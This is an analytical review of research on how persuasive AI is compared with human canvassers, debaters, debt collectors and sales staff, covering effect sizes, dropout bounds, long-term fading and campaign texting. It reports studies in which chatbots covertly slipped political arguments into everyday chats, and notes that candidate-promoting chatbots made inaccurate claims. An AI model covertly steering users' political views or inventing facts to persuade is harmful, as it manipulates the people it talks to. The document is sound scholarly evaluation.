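
The AI's advantage over human persuaders on policy may matter least to an organisation that wants action, because it was largest among people who began opposed to a stance, and they are the least likely to sign or give afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that studies of attitudes alone may overlook AI's ability to mobilise people who already agree but haven't acted. Those are usually the people worth approaching for a petition or a fundraising appeal.

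### Larger sums

The first petition experiment provides a small test of higher stakes, because the researchers randomly set the bonus at £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. AI increased donations by an average of 8 pence across all four amounts, and by 12 pence for the £2 and £4 bonuses. If equal numbers of people received each amount, the average increase for the two smaller bonuses would be about 4 pence. The increase would then be roughly 5% of the money available for the smaller bonuses and 4% for the larger ones.

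AI's effect grew almost in proportion to the bonus. That is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to use AI to raise larger sums, but £4 is still a small windfall, and the experiment gives no basis for assuming the trend would continue to a £40 gift or a monthly payment. Hackenburg and colleagues list large and recurring donations among the outcomes researchers still need to test.

### AI callers in debt collection

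Debt collection is a harsher test, because the person has to pay their own money and probably does not want the conversation. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese online lender's phone calls to borrowers who had missed a payment and owed an average of 1,128 yuan (about $160). Human callers did substantially better than AI.

In the randomised part of the study, the company assigned some overdue borrowers to human callers throughout. It assigned others to AI callers until the fifth day after the due date and to humans from the sixth. By the fifth day, the share of the overdue amount collected was 12 percentage points lower for the AI than for the human callers. Once humans took over, the gap narrowed to 2 points on day 10 and 0.8 on day 30, but it barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first dealt with the AI were also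 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

Choi and colleagues also compared debts just below and just above 300 yuan (about $42). The company left debts up to that limit almost entirely to AI, while humans took over larger ones by the sixth day. In this comparison, AI had collected 9 points less after about a month and was still roughly 5 points behind after a year.

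Human callers phoned more often, so the researchers also compared only the first call each borrower answered. AI calls were 31 seconds shorter on average. The share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with AI callers, and the share who paid the same day was 18 points lower. Borrowers who promised the AI they would pay were also less likely to keep their promise.

These callers were far cruder than Claude Opus 4.6. The company introduced them in 2018, and the cases date from 2021 and 2022. The callers had an obviously synthetic voice, sorted whatever the borrower said into seven categories and answered from a script. In 22% of calls, the AI ended the conversation after a long silence. We can therefore infer little from the results about how a current model would do on the same calls.

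Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine may not feel binding, and that people find it less unpleasant to break an obligation in front of a machine than a person. If the AI failed with borrowers mainly because it talked clumsily, current models should have closed much of the gap. But if it failed because borrowers felt no obligation to it, a more fluent AI could still do worse than a person whenever people know it is an AI. The fundraising experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since nobody told the donors whether their partner was an AI, and they gave within minutes, with no promise to keep.

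Lenders and landlords already use AI voice agents to collect debts. Futurism reports that one agent pursued a man over a $266 dispute with a former landlord that he had already settled. He drew the agent into a role-play about his debt before it passed him to a human, who confirmed that he owed nothing. The story doesn't show whether such agents collect more than people do.

### AI and human sellers

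An earlier sales experiment supports the idea that it matters whether people know they are talking to an AI. As Choi and colleagues describe it, Luo and colleagues (2019) had AI and human callers offer borrowers an attractive loan renewal. The AI callers sold as well as proficient human workers when they did not say they were AI, but their success rate fell by about 80% when they said so at the start of the call. People's attitudes to AI may have changed since then, and buying something useful is easier to agree to than paying off an overdue debt.

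A newer field trial found no such penalty in text chat. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales agent called Javo, which its developers had trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. On 20 websites selling furniture, holidays and beauty products, software randomly offered visitors a chat with either Javo, which introduced itself as an AI, or the site's own staff. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26% bought, booked or became a qualified sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. The relative difference was 0.5%, with an interval from −5.0% to +6.0%. Each conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with staff.

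This is evidence that the AI matched typical sales staff, not that it outperformed experts. The trial also suggests that general-purpose models, such as those in the expert comparison, may do worse than sales staff. Across 100 websites, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than GPT-5.2's when OpenAI's model had the same tools. If the same was true on the 20 staffed sites, GPT-5.2 would have converted about 9.3% of its chats (11.26/1.216), a lower rate than the human staff achieved.

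These figures don't deserve much weight, for several reasons. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that sells Javo, and did not register the study in advance. The plan counted Javo as no worse than humans if its shortfall was under 10%, but the results use a limit of 7%. Javo met both limits. Visitors also chose whether to open a chat, and the AI and human chat windows differed, so the people who talked to Javo may not have been comparable to those who talked to staff.

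The revenue figures are strange too. Javo reportedly raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with having no agent, and by 16.9% compared with GPT-5.2. Together, these figures would mean that adding GPT-5.2 reduced revenue by about 6% (1.100/1.169 = 0.94). That conflicts with an earlier trial that Tannenbaum cites, in which a generative-AI chatbot raised a retail platform's sales by 16.3%, although a bad chatbot could conceivably drive customers away. An independent trial would have to resolve the conflict before a shop could rely on either the comparison with GPT-5.2 or the one with human staff.

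## How far can the measurements be trusted, and how long do the effects last?

The AI's lead over human persuaders holds up under the usual checks on an experiment of this kind, at least for paid participants in typed conversations. But when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the same people again 5 to 10 months later, about 85% of the AI's effect on attitudes had disappeared.

### Politeness

After 15 minutes with someone arguing for the monarchy, participants can probably guess what the study is about. Some may raise their rating to be helpful, without having changed their mind, which psychologists call a demand effect. Subtracting the control group's average doesn't remove this effect, because nobody tried to persuade the control group.

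Politeness is less of a problem for the comparison between AI and humans, since both argued for the same stances and participants answered the same questions afterwards. If politeness adds 2 percentage points to the measured effect of any persuasive conversation, the AI's true effect is 10.9 points instead of 12.9 and the elite debaters' is 6.3 instead of 8.3, but the gap is still 4.6. If politeness instead accounts for a quarter of every effect, perhaps because people feel they owe more to a partner who has gone to more trouble, the gap shrinks by a quarter, to about 3.5 points. Politeness could explain the whole lead only if people were far more obliging to the AI than to the humans.

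A separate experiment gives some reason to doubt that people agree with a persuader just to please it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 participants talked to the same chatbot under different disclosures, and telling people that it intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. If people mainly wanted to please, that disclosure should have made it more persuasive. But a participant who reads such a warning may also conclude that the researchers want resistance, so the result doesn't rule out demand effects.

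The fundraising experiment is a stronger check because agreeing cost people money, though someone might give up 20 pence of a windfall to avoid looking mean. The follow-up survey helps more, because someone who agreed only out of politeness in October would have little reason to keep agreeing the following September, and might not even remember which side their partner had taken. Any effect that remained by then is more likely to be a real change of view.

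### Paid volunteers who come back

All the persuadees came from Prolific, which earlier research had found to provide better data than other crowdsourcing platforms. Before the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed an engagement test graded by GPT-4. This is sensible in a test of skill, because nobody can persuade a person who isn't reading, but it means that the measured effects apply to attentive people. Both the AI and the humans would presumably have persuaded a distracted audience less.

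The AI led in nearly all the subgroups the researchers examined, so a sample with a different mix of ages or political views would probably have given a similar result. But the subgroups can't represent people who would never sign up for online studies. People who distrust strangers on the internet, for example, might respond to AI and human persuaders quite differently from participants who were paid £12 an hour to chat with strangers.

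Repeated participation poses a statistical problem, because the average persuadee in the policy experiments had about four conversations. The statistical model allows for this by estimating how high or low each persuadee's ratings tend to be, much as it does for debaters who held many conversations.

The model also adjusts final ratings for how many conversations the person has already had. The adjustment is the same whoever their partner was, so on its own it can't show whether the AI's lead shrinks as people gain experience. Such shrinkage is plausible, because Claude's lead in the quiz experiment fell by about a point with each question. Hackenburg and colleagues report a separate check of whether their results are robust to repeated participation, which is more relevant here.

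The June version of the paper referred to a check that no persuadee saw the same issue twice. The November version limits this to a single experiment, and its appendix counts how often people discussed the same issue in more than one. Random assignment should spread these people across the AI and human groups, so they are unlikely to explain the AI's lead. They slightly complicate the follow-up, because someone who discussed the Parthenon Marbles first with a debater and months later with an AI has a single current opinion that reflects both conversations.

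### The control group and the top of the scale

The partner in the neutral chat was also an AI, so the AI's persuasive effect is easy to interpret. Both groups chatted with a machine, and only one heard an argument. The human persuaders' effect is harder to interpret because it also includes any effect of talking to a person instead of a machine. If simply talking to a person raised agreement by 1 pp, the debaters' arguments would account for 7.3 of the 8.3 pp. A neutral chat with a human would have separated the two effects, though its absence doesn't affect the AI's lead.

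A comparison with a neutral chat is also a comparison with a situation where nobody else is trying to persuade the person. If a canvasser would otherwise have moved them by 6.9 pp, replacing the canvasser with an AI that moves them by 12.9 pp adds only 5.9 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers need to find out how often AI displaces other persuasion before anyone can estimate its effects on society from its effects per conversation.

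The top of the rating scale reduces the AI's measured lead. Suppose, as an invented example, that a quarter of persuadees start at 95 and both kinds of persuader bring them to 100, while the AI leads by 6 points among the rest. The average lead is then only 4.5 points (0.75 × 6). Adjusting for starting views can't recover differences above the top of the scale, because they were never recorded. The £1 bonus imposes a similar limit, since people who would have given all of it anyway couldn't give more. Both limits shrink the better persuader's measured advantage, so they are more likely to have understated the AI's lead than to have exaggerated it.

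### Guessing who was on the other end

Nobody told persuadees whether their partner was human, but many may have worked it out, as most people did in the earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask them to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. As a result, we don't know how many people were unsure what their partner was, or whether the AI was more persuasive with them.

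The researchers asked how human the partner seemed. The constrained AI seemed more human than the unconstrained AI but persuaded people less, so seeming human can't have been the main source of the advantage. In the June version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Together with the experiment on disclosing persuasive intent, this suggests that people may be less bothered by learning that a machine wrote something than by learning that it is meant to persuade them. In the expert comparison, the AI and the humans each argued for one side throughout, so attentive participants could tell that either was trying to persuade them.

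If people discount arguments they believe came from an AI, the experiment understated how persuasive a well-disguised AI would be. If they trust AI more than people about facts, some of the AI's lead came from that trust rather than the quality of its messages. Asking participants after their last conversation to guess whether they had been talking to an AI would have provided some evidence without affecting earlier answers.

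### Dropout and Lee bounds

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but dropout can make them differ by the end. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched persuadees in each experiment left without giving a final answer. In the third and fourth experiments, dropout was unrelated to the kind of partner. In the first two, people with a human partner were more likely to drop out than people with an AI partner, including those in the neutral chat, possibly because of slow replies.

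Unequal dropout can bias the comparison in either direction. If people quit talking to the human persuaders out of boredom and would hardly have changed their views anyway, leaving them out makes the humans' average too high. If those who quit would have changed their views a lot, the humans' average is too low and the AI's lead is overstated. The researchers can't know which happened, because these people never gave a final rating.

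Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how much uneven dropout could distort a result. In an invented experiment with ten people in each group, all ten finish their conversation with the AI, but only nine finish with the human. The ten in the AI group move by 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20 and 40 points, an average of 12. The nine in the human group move by an average of 6, so the AI appears to lead by 6 points.

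The AI group contains one person too many for a fair comparison, someone who would have left if they had been given a human partner. We can't identify this person, so we try both extremes:

| Person removed from the AI group | AI's average | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| The one who moved most (40) | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| One of those who moved least (0) | 13.3 | 7.3 |

The Lee bounds are 2.9 and 7.3. Because even the lower one is above zero, dropout alone can't explain the AI's lead. In larger experiments, the share to remove is:

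Share removed = (share finishing with AI − share finishing with human) ÷ share finishing with AI

Suppose that 96% of people finish with the AI and 93% with a human. The share removed from the AI group is then 3/96, or about 3%. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier invented example, removing the highest 3% lowers the AI's average by about 1.4 points, which leaves most of a 5- or 6-point lead. With completion rates of 100% and 90%, the AI's average would fall by almost 4 points, leaving very little of that lead.

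Hackenburg and colleagues calculated Lee bounds for the main comparisons between AI and humans, and the lower bounds stayed above zero. The method assumes that anyone who would finish a conversation with a human would also finish one with the AI. A few people probably violate this assumption, for instance those who would finish a slow chat with a canvasser but quit when an AI sends six statistics at once. Overall dropout was so low that there can't have been enough of them to overturn the result.

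Some persuadees also never had a conversation. Those assigned to a human were less likely to be matched, because a human persuader had to be available. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, this didn't change who ended up in the analysis.

### The follow-up in September 2026

In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants back. The typical participant had talked to a persuader about 10 months earlier in the first two experiments, 5 months in the third and 4.5 months in the fundraising experiment. Participants from the policy experiments again rated their agreement on every issue they had discussed. The table shows effects in percentage points.

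| | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Humans' effect | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 27% |

The control group matters even more after ten months than it did on the day of the conversations. News over that time could move opinion on a Ukrainian peace deal or the state pension age by more than any of the conversations did, but the control group was exposed to the same news.

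The AI was still ahead months later, but this doesn't show that its persuasion lasts longer than a human's. If the humans' effect had faded at the same rate as the AI's, it would have been 1.1 pp instead of 0.4. Straight after the conversations, the confidence intervals for the individual human groups extended about 1.5 pp in each direction. Pooling the groups narrows the intervals, but losing participants and waiting for months widens them, so a difference of 0.7 pp could easily be due to chance.

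Of the 4,055 people from the policy experiments, 2,782 returned, or about 69%. That is a good rate after such a long gap, but the missing 31% far exceeds the dropout on the day of the conversations, and the AI's lead is now much smaller. If 70% of the people who talked to the AI had returned and 68% of those who talked to humans, the worst-case calculation above would cut the AI's lead by about 1.3 points, to almost nothing. An imbalance that large is unlikely, because most people had several conversations, often with different kinds of partner, and someone who didn't return is missing from all of them.

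The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they reused the preregistered statistical models and replaced only the outcome measure, which left them little freedom to search for a flattering analysis. They also had no obvious motive to do so, since the result makes their main finding less dramatic.

In a follow-up, people from the fundraising experiment received another £1 and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues could not detect any remaining effect on donations, but they could have missed a small one. If Claude's original effect of 21.3 pence had faded to 15% of its size, as its effect on attitudes did, about 3 pence would have remained. The interval for the canvassers' original effect extended about 5 pence on each side of the estimate, so a follow-up with fewer people would probably have missed an effect of 3 pence. The paper gives the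 number of people who returned only in its appendix.

### Earlier follow-ups

Studies with shorter intervals generally found that more of the effect remained. In their *Science* study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. If about 39% of the effect carried over each month, less than 1% would be left after five months. Because 15% remained in the later follow-up, views appear to slip back quickly at first and much more slowly after that. The two studies used different models and issues, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how the effect fades.

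Changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 conspiracy believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Perhaps a person who learns that the main evidence for a theory is false has no reason to return to it, while someone who comes to favour a higher pension age will soon hear the case against it again.

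In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about that study, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The paper and its analysis code applied different rules for screening participants, and an error in merging data had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues say that their corrected analysis gives results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and the journal is evaluating it. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The article doesn't mention whether these included a two-month follow-up, so the evidence that belief drops is stronger than the evidence that the drop lasts.

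The effects even grew over time in one small experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). Its 53 participants judged moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a neutral one. Immediately after the conversations, the shifts ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, depending on the judgement. Two weeks later, they ranged from 1.0 to 2.1. The increase may have occurred because people kept thinking about the scenarios or felt bound by positions they had stated. With so few participants, the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone bases a theory on the increase. Two weeks is also too short to contradict what happened to policy views over months.

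### What fading means

The original effects could have been real even though they faded. People often hold loose opinions on questions such as university free speech, and a good argument can move them until they hear another one. Agreement that people expressed out of politeness would also fade, so we can't tell from the decline alone how much of the 12.9 pp was sincere. The human persuaders' effect also nearly vanished, so it is hard to argue that AI persuasion is uniquely shallow.

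Typed conversations with paid strangers evidently didn't reproduce the durable changes that canvassers had achieved in earlier field experiments, at least for human persuaders as a whole. The pooled 0.4 pp includes laypeople and debaters, so the canvassers, whose conversations were also more recent, may have had a larger lasting effect.

How much fading matters depends on when the person has to act. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor later loses interest, and a petition signature still counts. For decisions people make on the spot, the immediate effect is therefore the right figure. For a decision ten months away, 1.9 pp is a much better guide than 12.9 pp, and the AI's lead over a human persuader is about 1.5 pp.

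That applies to a single conversation, but many people talk to AI every day. Nobody knows whether a second or tenth conversation on the same issue would restore the lost effect, add to it or bore people. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. An experiment could settle it by randomly assigning people to one, three or six conversations on the same issue and measuring their views at the same later date.

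### Data, funding and replication

Anyone can download the data and code needed to reproduce the expert comparison's reported results. The public files also include measures calculated from the conversations, such as claim counts, but only 24 of the nearly 19,000 transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, doesn't allow researchers to share the rest, because many contain personal data and someone could use transcripts labelled with their results to train a more persuasive AI. The second worry has some basis, because in the *Science* study a reward model that predicted persuasiveness made open models more persuasive.

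Outside researchers can recalculate the AI's lead from the ratings, but without access to the transcripts they can't check whether the automated system counted claims correctly, whether the claims were relevant, or how often the AI used tactics that most people would call manipulative. The claim-density explanation is therefore harder to verify than the lead itself. Letting a few outside researchers read the transcripts under supervision would be a reasonable compromise.

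The institute also funded the work and provided engineers. It doesn't sell AI models, so it has no commercial stake in AI winning, but an organisation that exists to study AI risks has some interest in finding them. Preregistration limits how much that interest could have shaped the main results. Honest mistakes are probably the greater danger. Kobi Hackenburg designed and ran all four experiments, did the statistical analysis and drafted the paper, with input from colleagues. The GPT-4 debate study and the conspiracy study were both published with calculation or data-handling errors, and the unexplained change in the expert comparison's fundraising figures is a good reason for someone else to rerun the code.

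No other team has yet published a replication of the contest with experts. The closest precedent, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4 against human persuasion experts with 4,955 participants. It isn't an independent replication, because it compared written messages rather than live conversations and two of its four authors also worked on the contest.

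Other teams have confirmed parts of the result. The experiments with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed AI outperforming untrained people in conversation, though only under some conditions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that one openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved views on universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use. If ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.36 would be about 11 percentage points, close to the AI's effect in the expert comparison. This supports the size of the AI's effect, but the experiment had no human persuaders, so it didn't test whether AI outperforms experts.

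Published critics mostly accept the laboratory result and dispute how far it extends. Tadepalli accepts that the AI was superior in studies and asks why this hasn't appeared elsewhere. Linch calls the finding robust within its narrow setting but thinks the paper substantially overstates the donation result, because people were deciding about fractions of a pound. Linch also raises the possibility that laboratory experiments understate what a model can do, because they face practical and ethical limits.

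A full replication would be expensive because it needs dozens of skilled persuaders online at the same hours as the participants. It would probably use newer models, which would make a different result harder to interpret. The most useful version would involve a different research team and canvassing firm, let the human persuaders paste in their own notes, and preregister follow-ups at a week, a month and six months.

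## Does the advantage carry over to election campaigns?

There is little sign so far that AI's advantage over human persuaders carries over to real elections. In experiments, chatbots can change people's preferences between candidates, often by more than political advertisements do. But few voters reply when a campaign's chatbot texts them, and fewer still go on to have the kind of conversation in which AI beat debaters and canvassers.

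### Chatbots that argue for candidates

The best evidence that AI could sway an election comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), in which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before real elections. In the American experiment, which Vargiu and Nai describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the AI to be respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to each participant's stated political preferences. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

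In the US, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for the candidate it argued for by about 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale. People who had opposed the candidate moved most, by nearly 4 points according to PsyPost, which gives the example of Trump supporters warming to Harris. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points, and in Massachusetts the effect on support for the ballot measure was also in double digits. About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

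One explanation for the small American effect is that people change their minds least on questions they have already settled. By late 2024, most Americans had held an opinion of Trump for years, while few people in Massachusetts had probably thought much about psychedelics. The Canadian and Polish results fit this explanation less well, since those elections were high-profile too. If the explanation is roughly right, AI should matter more in referendums and obscure local races than in presidential elections.

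Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they say realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose, because a shift of 2–3 points on a preference scale is not a shift of 2–3% of votes. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI with campaign advertisements directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

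Lin and colleagues fact-checked thousands of the chatbots' statements and found most of them accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though both had instructions to stick to the truth. Of the 27 rhetorical strategies the researchers analysed, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. A campaign that wants a persuasive chatbot will therefore want it to make many factual claims, some of which will be wrong.

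Lin and colleagues did not test human persuaders, so their results suggest that AI can be more persuasive than an advertisement, but not that it would be more persuasive than a volunteer canvassing door to door. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and had agreed to talk to it anyway. A campaign can't count on voters knowing this or agreeing to talk.

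### Why reach matters

An election campaign's influence depends on how many people engage with it as well as how far each one moves:

Votes gained = people contacted × share who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect left on election day

A small number at any step in this chain makes the result small. Suppose 50,000 people see an advertisement and it wins over 0.5% of them, or 250 voters. If only 1,000 people talk to a campaign's chatbot, the chatbot would have to win over 25% of them to gain as many votes.

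In their *Science* study of 19 models, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues described a "critical bottleneck" for AI persuasion. Long conversations full of information work best, but it is unclear how many people would take part in them outside a survey. Simon likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says getting attention is difficult.

Low cost could compensate for low engagement. Simon cites a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, in which Zhongren Chen and five colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48–75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. A campaign with a million dollars could therefore persuade 13,000–21,000 voters with AI, compared with 10,000 without it. That saving would be useful, but it would not revolutionize campaigning.

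A conversation costs very little to generate, so most of the $48–75 presumably goes to recruiting people to talk, which makes the estimate sensitive to how willing they are. The estimate also came from experiments in which chatbots were only about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. If newer models persuade twice as many of the people they talk to and reaching those people costs the same, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by half. But Chen and colleagues concluded that traditional methods were much easier to scale up, because campaigns can always buy more advertising, while chatbots are limited by the number of people who want to chat.

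### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 US midterms gave the first real indication of how many people want to chat with a campaign's chatbot. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots worked from material the campaigns had approved and could hold thousands of conversations a day. They recorded what voters cared about, and some also tried to change voters' minds.

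Tadepalli, citing CBS News, writes that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That hour may include long gaps between messages. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the same 10–20% refers to people who exchange ten or more texts, which is a more useful definition of a real conversation.

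NPR's figures come from the AI texting industry and are hard to reconcile. The article puts the response rate at 5–10%. But Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, told NPR that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts. Both figures could be right if the firm texted each voter several times or didn't count a one-word reply as a conversation. Even so, a campaign can't safely assume that one voter in ten will talk to its chatbot.

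Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026 is the best-documented case. Defend Our Courts, which supported the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired the company Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. Its chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, about 0.9%. Deseret News (2026) reports that the conversations took place in less than three weeks.

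Taylor won easily. The chatbot may have helped, but 10,000 replies are unlikely to have decided the race, and some of the people who replied would have voted for Taylor anyway. The published figures include only the numbers of texts and replies, with no comparison to similar voters who received no texts, so we can't tell from them whether the chatbot changed any votes.

They also come from organisations with an interest in the answer. Defend Our Courts wanted to show that it had spent its money well. Convos is looking for customers, so it has an obvious reason to present Wisconsin as a success. Its co-founder Tom Carroll told NPR that the company hoped to work with more than 100 campaigns in 2026, and it had reached about half that number by July. Convos has also published its own case study of the race, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

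Campaigns may find these chatbots useful even if the chatbots persuade hardly anyone. Carroll told Deseret News that Convos gives its clients detailed information about voters' questions and frustrations. Any campaign would benefit from reading ten thousand people's own explanations of what bothers them, though people who reply to a chatbot aren't a random sample of voters.

### An estimate for 100,000 voters

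The figures above allow a rough estimate of how many votes a campaign would gain by having AI text 100,000 people. The table shows three scenarios, and the last row is the product of the others.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters texted | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who reply | 0.9% | 1.7% | 10% |
| Share of those who have a real conversation | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Share of those whose vote changes | 1% | 3% | 21% |
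| Share of that change left on election day | One-third | One-third | All |
| Votes gained | 0.3 | 2.6 | 420 |

The reply rates come from Wisconsin, from the campaign that spoke to CBS News and from the top of NPR's range. The share of people who have a real conversation also comes from NPR. In the low scenario, a conversation changes slightly more votes than an advertisement. The middle scenario uses the top of the American range from Lin and colleagues, with a crude conversion of each point on their scale to one vote per hundred people. The high scenario uses 21%, the effect of a single open conversation about basic income in an experiment described below. The one-third figure is the share of the effect that remained after a month in the American experiment. The high scenario omits it because it assumes people vote immediately after the conversation.

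The estimate rests on several other assumptions:

- Everyone who receives a text votes. If only 60% do, the gains fall by 40%.
- People who reply are as easy to persuade as paid participants. They may be easier if they are really undecided, or harder if they reply because they want an argument.
- People who don't have a real conversation are unaffected. In fact, some may learn something from a short reply, and others may resent the text.
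- The chatbot changes how people vote but not whether they vote. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* suggests that ordinary texts have a small effect on turnout.
- The other side does nothing in response.

The last assumption probably makes AI look more persuasive than it would be in a campaign. Opponents can text the same voters and attack the chatbot itself. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read a short message saying it was biased against their side. A chatbot that works for a candidate is biased by design, and the rival campaign will tell voters so.

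The high scenario produces 1,400 times as many votes as the low one, so none of these numbers should be read as a forecast. The calculation is more useful for working out when AI texting would pay off. If each text cost three cents (an invented price), texting 100,000 people would cost $3,000, and the campaign would need to gain 30 votes to match the $100 per voter of traditional methods. The middle scenario falls far short of that, while the high one easily exceeds it. Even with the 21% effect, the middle scenario would produce only 18 votes if two-thirds of the effect faded before election day.

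AI's advantage over human persuaders is even smaller than these totals. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect was 1.9 times that of professional canvassers (12.9/6.9). If the same ratio applied to votes, human texters would gain 1.4 votes in the middle scenario, compared with AI's 2.6, and about 225 in the high one, compared with AI's 420. AI would therefore gain between about one and about 200 more votes than human texters for every 100,000 people texted.

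A campaign of this size also doesn't need AI to handle the replies. Volunteers could manage the middle scenario's 255 real conversations in about 60 hours, at 14 minutes each, the median in the policy experiments. AI saves more labour at Wisconsin's scale, where 10,000 conversations of that length would take more than 2,300 hours, although most of the Wisconsin conversations were probably much shorter.

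### Persuasion by a chatbot people already use

Millions of people already talk to a popular chatbot every day, so the company that runs it doesn't have to persuade anyone to reply. It could tell the chatbot to slip political arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which is the best field evidence available.

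They built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Recruitment was itself a lesson in reach. The researchers emailed invitations to 4.97 million voters, offering paid surveys and tasks, and 4,423 enrolled, which is fewer than one in a thousand. (Many of the emails probably went unread.)

Participants first used the service for four weeks to get familiar with it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group, the chatbot had instructions to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end of the eight weeks, people in one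 of these two groups had a single conversation with a different chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else talked to that second chatbot about autumn.

| | Covert, over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect on a yes-or-no vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

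Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The covert effect on attitudes was only just statistically significant, and the effect on the imagined vote could easily be zero. The 21 points slightly overstate AI's effect, because Velez and colleagues counted a neutral answer as a vote against, so a supporter who moved from "somewhat support" to neutral became a lost vote. But the same rule applied to both methods, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

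Part of the explanation is that the covert chatbot rarely raised basic income, doing so in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end of the study.

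Basic income was also easy to bring up, since everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Conversations about the midterms made up about 0.7%, even though the eight weeks ran through August and September of an election year. Claude's ordinary users also seldom discuss elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations in late September 2026, in which about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

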